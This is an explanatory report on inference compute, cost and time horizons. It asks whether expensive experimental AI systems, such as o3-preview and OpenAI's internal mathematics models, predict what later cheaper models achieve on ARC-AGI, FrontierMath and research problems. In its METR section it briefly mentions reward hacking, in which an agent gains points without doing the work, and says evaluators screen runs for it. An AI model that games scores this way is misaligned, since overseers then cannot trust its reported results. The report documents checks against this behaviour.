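# Do expensive experimental AI systems predict what cheaper models can do? Inference compute, cost and measured time horizons

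## What do evaluators mean by inference compute and time horizon?

Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computing power that a trained AI model uses while it works on a task. It does not include the computing power used to train the model. The same model can use very different amounts of inference compute. For example, given a visual puzzle with a single correct answer, an experimental system might make a thousand separate attempts and submit the most common answer. A product built on the same model might make one attempt and submit that answer. The thousand attempts cost about a thousand times as much and will usually score better.

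AI developers sometimes announce results from an expensive system well before they sell anything comparable, as OpenAI did with its o3 preview in December 2024. An experimental system is a model, with or without extra software around it, that its developer shows or tests but does not sell in that form. A production model is one that customers can use, at a set price and with set limits on how long it may work. Forecasters want to know whether an experimental system's score predicts what production models will do, and after how long. The answer depends on how much compute the experimental system used and what the score measures.

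### Tokens, budgets and attempts

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers charge by the token. A model that reasons before it answers may write many thousands of tokens of reasoning that the customer never sees but still pays for. The token count measures inference compute only roughly, because a large model does more computation per token than a small one. Evaluators often prefer to compare models by dollar cost, though prices also include the seller's margin.

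An evaluator normally sets a token budget, the largest number of tokens the model may use on one attempt. When the model reaches it, the testing software ends the attempt, and unfinished work usually counts as a failure. Many products also have a reasoning-effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high, that affects how long the model thinks and therefore how much of the budget it tends to use. On low effort, a model may answer a hard question after a few thousand tokens and leave most of its budget unused.

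Evaluators also have to choose a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and lets it take many steps. With a scaffold, a model can run a program, read the error message and try again. People call the model and scaffold together an agent. The choice of scaffold can affect the score. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents, ran five models on the same tasks in two testing programs, its own Vivaria and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. The effect was modest, and it almost vanished on a newer set of tasks.

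Spending can be serial or parallel. Serial spending goes into one long attempt, in which each step can build on the last. Parallel spending goes into many separate shorter attempts, and the usual statistic for it is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, and a chance above 99.9% in a thousand. The extra attempts only help somebody who can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run a thousand candidate programs against a set of tests and keep one that passes. If a puzzle has no such check, the system has to choose by another rule, such as taking the most common answer. Under that rule, a correct answer that appears ten times in a thousand attempts loses to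 any wrong answer that appears more often.

### The score curve

Let s(x) be a model's score when it uses an amount x of compute per task, measured in tokens or money. The plot of s(x) against x is the model's score curve. The inverse, s⁻¹(y), is the smallest amount of compute per task at which the model scores y. The numbers below are invented for a test of 100 tasks and a model that costs $10 per million tokens.

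| Tokens per task | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1 | 30 |
| 1 million | $10 | 50 |
| 10 million | $100 | 65 |
| 100 million | $1,000 | 67 |

Two evaluators can run this model on the same tasks and honestly report different scores. If one sets a budget of 1 million tokens and the other sets 10 million, the first will report 50% and the second 65%. A reader who sees only the percentages could easily think they had tested different models. Publishing the budget beside the score removes the confusion. Publishing the whole curve is better still, though there are more compact ways to summarise it.

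The inverse function gives the cost of reaching a score. Here s⁻¹(50) is $10 and s⁻¹(65) is $100, so raising the score from 50 to 65 multiplies the cost by ten. The curve then reaches a plateau, where a further tenfold increase in spending adds only two points, and s⁻¹(80) has no value within this range. A later model that solves 65 tasks for $10 matches the old one at a tenth of the cost, but a later model that solves 80 does something the old one could not do at any of these prices. Evaluators therefore distinguish three things that a single score at a single budget mixes together: a model's reach (which tasks it can solve at all), its reliability (how often it solves those) and its efficiency (how many tokens it needs to do so).

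Evaluators can draw the curve by running one long attempt and recording the agent's progress at various points, or by running separate attempts with different budgets. The two methods may give different results, because an agent told it has 100 million tokens may plan differently from one limited to a million.

### From human hours to a time horizon

A score of 65% also depends on which tasks the test contains. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that is easier to interpret, the time horizon, which METR has used since. It is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled human takes, at which an AI agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

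To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Their shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks was to speed up a tool for simulating trades by writing custom code for graphics chips. In the two collections that held the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and the average excludes the failures. Where METR has no usable human time, it uses an estimate.

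Next the agent attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses six runs, each with a token limit and a time limit. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task gives a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, the pass mark is a level of human performance. METR's staff then review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the points without doing the work. They also check whether the token budget was large enough, because a horizon, like any other score, can change with the budget.

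METR then fits a curve to each agent's passes and fails:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, while h and b are numbers that METR estimates for each agent. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b determines how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer, which is easier to see in the form of odds:

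P / (1 − P) = (h / t)^b

For the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. The odds are then 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. So b(ln h − ln t) = 1.386, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h · exp(−1.386 / b)

If h = 12 hours and b = 0.6, the 80% time horizon is 12 × exp(−1.386/0.6) ≈ 1.19 hours, or about 71 minutes. The same agent would succeed at about 60% of six-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 12 hours.

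These are realistic values. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12.0 hours for 50% and 70 minutes for 80%. (METR's own fits use logarithms to base 2, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out, so a b of 0.6 corresponds to a slope of about 0.42 there.)

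The ratio between the two horizons depends only on b. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which in the formula means a b between about 0.77 and 1. For Opus 4.6 the factor is ten. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 50% horizon of only 6.4 hours in the same file but an 80% horizon of 90 minutes, so Opus 4.6 is well ahead at 50% and behind at 80%. This reversal is weak evidence of a real difference because the uncertainty ranges overlap. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a curve with one shared slope for all AIs predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on eleven of twelve measures. With a shared slope, every AI's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the reversal disappears.

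The 50% figure is also uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Cotra (2026), writing from inside METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that there are few very long tasks and that many of their human times are guesses. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, 31 take a human eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

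Human times are also a weak point for shorter tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, put the failed human attempts back into the calculation and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, meaning the time the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and they also trusted the trend more than any single horizon. Difficulty for AIs does not rise evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly harder for AIs than two-minute tasks, so growth from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to five hours.

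The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent runs. People most often misread the horizon as the agent's running time, as Metavert's page does when it describes METR as measuring "how long an AI system can work independently". METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The horizon formula includes neither the agent's running time nor its cost. To tell whether the agent was cheaper than a human, one needs the cost ratio, which is the AI's cost to complete a task divided by what a human would be paid to complete it.

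An agent also cannot reach a long time horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault, so an agent has to spend its inference compute serially.

A 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. METR examined the results of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of the tasks. With the pattern METR found, the figure is nearer two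 thirds, so applying the pass@k formula to an average success rate gives an estimate that is far too high.

### Three questions about transfer

Transfer is the degree to which cheaper models later match an expensive system's score under comparable conditions. For example, if an experimental system solves 80% of a set of puzzles at $1,000 each, transfer is how close cheaper models later come to 80%. People who argue about transfer are often asking different questions.

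Whether the released version of that same system also solves 80% is a question about one developer's product. Answering it requires testing the product on the same puzzles, with its real settings and limits. The developer may have changed the model between the demonstration and the release, or capped how long it can think. A lower score for the product would matter to customers, but it would not show that the demonstration was false.

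A forecaster is more likely to ask whether any later, cheaper model will reach 80%, whoever makes it. On the score curve, this means asking whether s⁻¹(80) falls from one generation of models to the next, and how fast. A disappointing release does not answer the question, because a rival's cheaper model might pass 80% a year later.

An employer will care more about whether the ability holds on ordinary work that nobody designed as a test. A cheap model could match the 80% exactly without showing that it does. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. They also found that, on real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times, so a two-hour horizon roughly describes work that takes a newcomer two hours, and an experienced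 colleague might finish it in a fraction of that time.

METR has since tried to test less tidy work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve on tasks that a computer can check, but when they had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

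In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style 80% horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam calculates that the benchmark figures are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a general index of AI capability, and company work differs from METR's tasks in more ways than messiness. The finding that benchmark horizons are longer is easier to believe, since METR found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of leaving the scoring to a program.

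## What happened when OpenAI's o3 preview became a released product?

OpenAI's o3 is the best documented case for comparing an experimental system with the product that followed it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, before it was for sale, and had the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests for AI, measure its performance. That early system is now called o3-preview. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI began selling a model called o3, which did much worse when ARC Prize tested it on the same hidden puzzles.

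### The test of December 2024

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a collection that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. Each puzzle has a few worked examples, typically three, and each example is a pair of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid of at most 30 by 30 cells, and submit up to two answers. One puzzle requires drawing a line between the single blue squares and turning every rectangle it crosses blue. Willison (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that o3-preview failed this puzzle even with thousands of dollars of computing. Two people who tried a hidden set of the puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

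At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested the system at two levels of compute. On the cheaper setting, o3-preview made 6 internal attempts, or samples, at each puzzle. On the more expensive one it made 1,024. The limit of two submitted answers still applied, so the system had to choose among its samples. OpenAI did not explain how it chose, and ARC Prize could only guess that a second model judged them. These are the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with the token counts worked out per puzzle:

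| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 hidden puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per hidden puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Minutes per hidden puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |

Dividing the tokens by the samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, so the extra compute on the hidden puzzles all went to running more samples in parallel. About 172 times as much compute raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, or 1.6 points per doubling. The model also mattered. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had reached only 5%, and ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra compute would have brought the GPT-4 generation up to o3-preview's level.

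### What the test cost

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost by multiplying the token counts by another model's price. ARC Prize has made three such estimates, and they differ widely.

The original figure for the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles, which Willison recorded at the time, was $6,677. That works out at about $60 per million tokens, or $20 for each hidden puzzle. OpenAI did not disclose the cost of the expensive run. Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 to get a rough estimate of $1.15 million for the public set. That is probably too high, because the expensive run used only 86 times as many tokens on the public puzzles.

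In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to estimating o3 preview's cost from the prices of o1-pro, a much more expensive OpenAI model. This raised the estimate tenfold, to around $200 per puzzle on the cheaper setting. Multiplying by 172 gives $34,400 per puzzle for the expensive setting. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* also gives the $200 figure, but an arithmetical error makes its figure for the expensive setting $3,400. At o1-pro prices, the cheaper run on the hidden puzzles would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit under which ARC Prize had admitted it to the public leaderboard.

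ARC Prize reversed most of the increase in December 2025, when it adopted the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. It now estimates $26 per hidden puzzle for the cheaper run and $4,560 for the more expensive one. One entry, for the cheaper run on the public puzzles, still uses the March price. The token counts have not changed, but any comparison of a later model's cost with o3-preview's depends on which of the three estimates is used.

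### The released model

In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 41% on the hidden puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still well below the preview's cheaper result. With 100 puzzles, each score has a standard error of four or five points, so luck is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap between the preview's cheaper result and the released model's medium-effort score.

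At high effort, the model usually timed out or failed to respond. It answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this score off the leaderboard because the 37 puzzles were not a random sample. Earlier answers were more often correct than later ones, and the puzzles with no answer tended to be ones that models using less compute had failed. The run had mostly finished the easy puzzles, so its score doesn't show that the released model matched the preview at high effort, even though it lies between the preview's two scores.

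o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released at the same time, scored 42% at medium effort and 89% at high effort, but the high-effort score covers only the 29 puzzles it answered. Taken at face value, that score would make it better than o3, which got 82% of the 37 puzzles it answered at high effort. That is about 30 correct answers, so o3's high-effort score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30%, if it had failed every missing puzzle, to 93%, if it had solved them all. ARC Prize expected fuller testing to lower the 82%. It also found that, on puzzles that both settings solved, high effort used more tokens than medium to reach the same answer.

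### Why the gap cannot be put down to compute alone

OpenAI told ARC Prize that the product did not offer the level of compute used for o3-preview. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that ARC Prize also said on X that all the compute levels on sale were smaller than the version it had tested. OpenAI confirmed four differences besides compute. The product used a different model, accepted images as input while the preview handled only text, and was tuned for chat and product use. OpenAI had also trained the preview on ARC puzzles, but had not directly trained the product on them.

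To see why this matters, let P be the preview's score curve and R the released model's, and let x and y be the compute that each used. The gap between their scores splits into two parts:

P(x) − R(y) = [P(x) − P(y)] + [P(y) − R(y)]

The first bracket is how much the preview's score would have dropped if it had been limited to the product's compute. The second is the difference between the two models at equal compute, which includes the effects of image input, product tuning and ARC training. Separating the two brackets requires P(y), the preview's score at the product's compute. ARC Prize did not measure it, and customers could not because the preview never went on sale. Running the released model at the preview's compute would also have helped, but OpenAI did not offer that much.

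The preview's own results are weak evidence about whether the two models differed. Its score rose by 1.6 points per doubling of compute. If it fell at the same rate below six samples, losing 22.7 points would take about 14 halvings, or a roughly 20,000-fold cut in compute. That would leave 17 tokens per puzzle, too few to write out most answer grids. A simple extension of the published curve therefore can't explain the gap. Either the preview's score drops much more steeply at low compute, or the two models differed. A steep drop is quite possible, because a system with one sample can't choose among several answers, and a product might also shorten each attempt, which the December test never tried.

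The effect of the training data is just as hard to isolate, and ARC Prize has described its amount in two ways. In December 2024, ARC Prize wrote that OpenAI had trained the system on "75% of the Public Training set", which is about 300 of that set's 400 puzzles. In April 2025, it wrote "75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". The full dataset has at least 900 puzzles (400 training, 400 public evaluation and 100 hidden), so three quarters of it would be at least 675, and at least 275 of those would have had to come from the sets reserved for testing. The December wording is more likely to be correct, and the April wording looks like loose shorthand. The December wording is more specific and appears in a note on what OpenAI had disclosed, and the same article also mentions the public training set in its opening lines.

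Training on 300 of these puzzles was legitimate because, as Chollet and colleagues explain, the training set exists to teach test-takers the format and the basic concepts, such as objects and counting. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of the preview without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many points it added. The released model may also have benefited from the puzzles, since they are on the internet and could have entered its training data indirectly.

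### The same gap in mathematics

OpenAI also announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Most rival models scored around 2% at the time. FrontierMath, created by the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians that typically take a specialist several hours. On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own test of the released o3, which scored about 10%.

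The December announcement had included two scores. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent, independent test says try 10*, notes that OpenAI's Mark Chen had attributed the headline result, above 25%, to "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that OpenAI's published lower score matched the one Epoch measured for the released o3. Elliot Glazer of Epoch wrote that the institute did not know what the higher score meant. It could have come from extreme compute, tools, scaffolding, a majority vote or some combination. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model.

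Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the difference between Epoch's results and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold, more inference compute, or an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used a later set of 290. The choice of problems cannot explain the whole difference. The released model's score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. If the later set contains the earlier one, and all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, the model would have scored 16% on those, still below OpenAI's 25%.

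Extra compute could plausibly account for the rest. When OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent 16 times on FrontierMath, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 27% after one run to 49% after all 16, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Voting among the attempts would probably score less than 49%, but a gain of 15 points is possible.

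Another suspicion was that OpenAI's access to the benchmark had given it an unfair advantage. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that the company had the problems and solutions except for 50 held-out questions. Epoch later checked a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, for signs of such an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 52% of the main problems to which OpenAI had solutions and 42% of the held-out ones. On the hardest problems, it solved 25% of those to which OpenAI had solutions and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring about OpenAI's practice, but they do not directly test the December 2024 score.

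### How later models did

In mid-2025, the best released models scored below o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1, but they were very cheap. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 68% and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 65.7%. By December, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 90.5%, above both of the preview's scores. So a released model must have first passed the preview's lower score, 75.7%, in the second half of 2025. AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2* gives GPT-5.2's release date as 11 December 2025, nine days less than a year after the o3 announcement.

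| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Grok 4 | mid-2025 | about 68% | about $1 |
| GPT-5 | mid-2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | about $12 |

The cost for GPT-5.2 Pro follows from OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, that it was roughly 390 times cheaper than o3-preview. That ratio assumes the latest of the three price estimates. It would be about 290 with the original prices and about 2,900 with those of March 2025. But GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher than the preview's expensive setting, and it cost less than the preview's cheaper setting under all three estimates.

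Some of this improvement may be specific to the test. ARC Prize (2025) believes that newer models are overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, meaning that they have trained on so much similar material that even hidden puzzles are not entirely new to them. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. ARC Prize cannot tell how much this familiarity helps. It would weaken the comparison with the released o3 more than the comparison with o3-preview, which had also trained on ARC puzzles. Scores have since approached the maximum. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98.5% for the model of that name in September. OpenAI's table lists each model's best score at any effort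 level and omits the cost per puzzle.

On FrontierMath, released products had matched the 25.2% OpenAI reported for o3 preview by October 2025. Epoch AI measured GPT-5 at 25% with its usual budget of 100,000 tokens and at 29% with 1 million. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, scored 27% on a single run. Epoch raised its standard budget to 1 million tokens the next month. In Epoch's 2026 testing, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the main problems.

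Later scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones because Epoch released a second version of the benchmark in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board but that the ranking of models stayed similar. Epoch AI's *o3* now lists a score of 33% for the released o3, apparently on the corrected problems. That is higher than the 25.2% OpenAI announced for the preview, but it does not show that the product caught up, because Epoch had changed the questions. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set in June. On the hardest problems (Tier 4), OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

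### Which kinds of transfer held

The o3 model that OpenAI released a few months later did not reach either of the ARC-AGI-1 scores announced for o3-preview, or the higher of its two FrontierMath scores. It did reach the lower FrontierMath score.

o3-preview's performance carried over to later models on both tests within a year. In December 2024, ARC Prize had predicted that the cost of such performance would fall quickly, and said that people should plan for AI to compete with human workers on price. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. By its latest estimates, o3-preview therefore cost about 5 times as much as a person on the cheaper setting and about 900 times as much on the expensive one. GPT-5.2 Pro cost a little over twice as much as a person. GPT-5 cost a tenth as much as a person but solved only two thirds of the puzzles.

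It is much less clear whether the ability carried over to other work. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, the released o3 scored below 3% at low and medium effort, and ARC Prize's early tests suggested that even the preview might score under 30% at high compute. A good score on ARC-AGI-1 also did not require broad ability. In December 2024, ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of low-compute entries from its own puzzle contest could score 81% on a private set.

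## Have other costly experimental results been matched by cheaper models?

Released models took about a year to pass o3-preview's scores on ARC-AGI-1. Other cases are needed to judge whether that delay is typical. Since 2024, AI developers have reported several results in contest mathematics, research mathematics and computer security from systems that the public could not buy at the time. In the clearest case, public models caught up in about three months. The others are harder to judge because the developer kept its spending private or because the answer was already public when someone tried to repeat the result.

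### The mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six problems for a maximum of 42 points. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to Google DeepMind (2025). AI systems first reached the silver standard in July 2024, when AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems for 28 points (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). They worked in formal languages, in which a computer can check each step.

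A year later OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level results. Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both systems scored 35 points, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. It worked in ordinary language and, Maginative reports, kept to the contest's 4.5-hour limit. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three members of OpenAI's team credit general-purpose training methods and extra test-time compute.

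Neither run's cost is public. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* offers an outsider's guess that some of the key advances behind the gold medals were ways of using much more compute relative to what a human would cost.

Within two months of the IMO, Google was selling a product with nearly the same name as the medal winner. In September 2025 an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached gold level at the world finals of a university programming contest, where it solved a problem that no student team had solved. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could already use a "lightweight version". As with o3, the shared name does not show equal performance, so the product's release date cannot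 be used as the date when a cheaper model matched the result.

The 2024 result has clearer successors in the gold-level systems, which beat it twelve months later. However, those systems were also experimental, and they did not use formal languages. A forecaster who had expected AlphaProof itself to become cheap would have been right that later systems would reach its score, but wrong about the method they would use.

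### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid gives slightly more, n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give more than n^(1 + o(1)) pairs, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows.

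On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has shown that δ can be 0.014.

OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. The company had been trying it on a collection of Erdős's problems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and Gowers, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to improve the presentation. That describes the successful attempt, but not how many other attempts failed.

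OpenAI later ran its models on the problem with varying amounts of compute and published a chart that METR describes as showing the probability of solving the problem at each level of test-time compute. The chart is more useful than a single success because the expected cost of a solution is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. If an attempt costs $100 and works one time in twenty, a solution costs $2,000 on average.

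Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, complained that OpenAI had revealed nothing about its prompts, training data or "computational resources consumed", Smithsonian Magazine reports. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) tried to estimate the cost from the 120-page summary of the model's reasoning that OpenAI had released. Rybin assumed that the full reasoning was 20 times as long, which would make it at most one or two million tokens. That would cost $100 or less at $50 per million tokens, the highest running cost Rybin knew of, and $540 at the price Rybin gives for GPT-5.5 Pro.

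The factor of 20 is a guess, and the estimate leaves out failed attempts and work on all the other Erdős problems. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, the successful attempt cost tens of thousands of dollars at most. The unreleased model was probably the scarce resource and compute a minor expense.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without bound in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

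OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures. The company started on 1 September with an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its best public model at the time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* confirms that the public had no access to the internal model. The group of agents that found the proof had about 10,000 working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems OpenAI tried.

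OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or $650 per agent. Both figures leave out the tokens the agents read, and the internal model may cost more to run than Astra.

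OpenAI's staff also steered the work. They asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. When a smaller group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other Millennium problems and showed them the solution. They also used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups and switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

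The Euler result took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes result took up to 880,000 agent-hours, about 176 times as many. A result from another laboratory, Anthropic, cost less than either. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* describes how a research model there improved a bound on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. The model raised the best known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2% for the share of the function's key zeros that lie on a particular line. It used 31 million output tokens, which would cost $1,550 at $50 per million. According to Anthropic, the person running it mostly sent messages such as "keep going".

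### Has a released model repeated such a result?

Repeating a known result is easier than finding it, because the people running the model already know that a solution exists and whether to ask for a proof or a disproof. Suppose an attempt costs $100 and the model succeeds in one attempt in a hundred on problems it can solve. Repeating a known success would then cost $10,000 on average. If the model could solve only one of 50 problems, a laboratory that didn't know which one and spent $10,000 on each would spend $500,000 looking for the same proof.

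Even a rumour that a problem has been solved can help others solve it. OpenAI launched its September effort after hearing that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for people with AI agents to find it.

Soon after the unit-distance announcement, Anthropic employees said that the company's Claude Mythos could solve the problem too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, they gave the problem to isolated copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and one copy summarised the promising ideas and passed them to others. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, but reportedly also found OpenAI's solution. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's. This is evidence that a rival laboratory had a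 similar ability, but it doesn't show that the ability had become cheap, because Mythos was also a restricted model.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also has a one-page disproof of a stronger form of the conjecture, which is easier to refute because it claims more. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* hosts a computer-checked version. The proof shows that, for every constant C, some arbitrarily large sets of n points have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) unit-distance pairs. OpenAI's result implies this one because its fixed δ eventually exceeds C/log log n, however large C is. C/log log n shrinks to zero for any given C, so the reverse does not follow. A model that found only this weaker result would not have matched OpenAI's.

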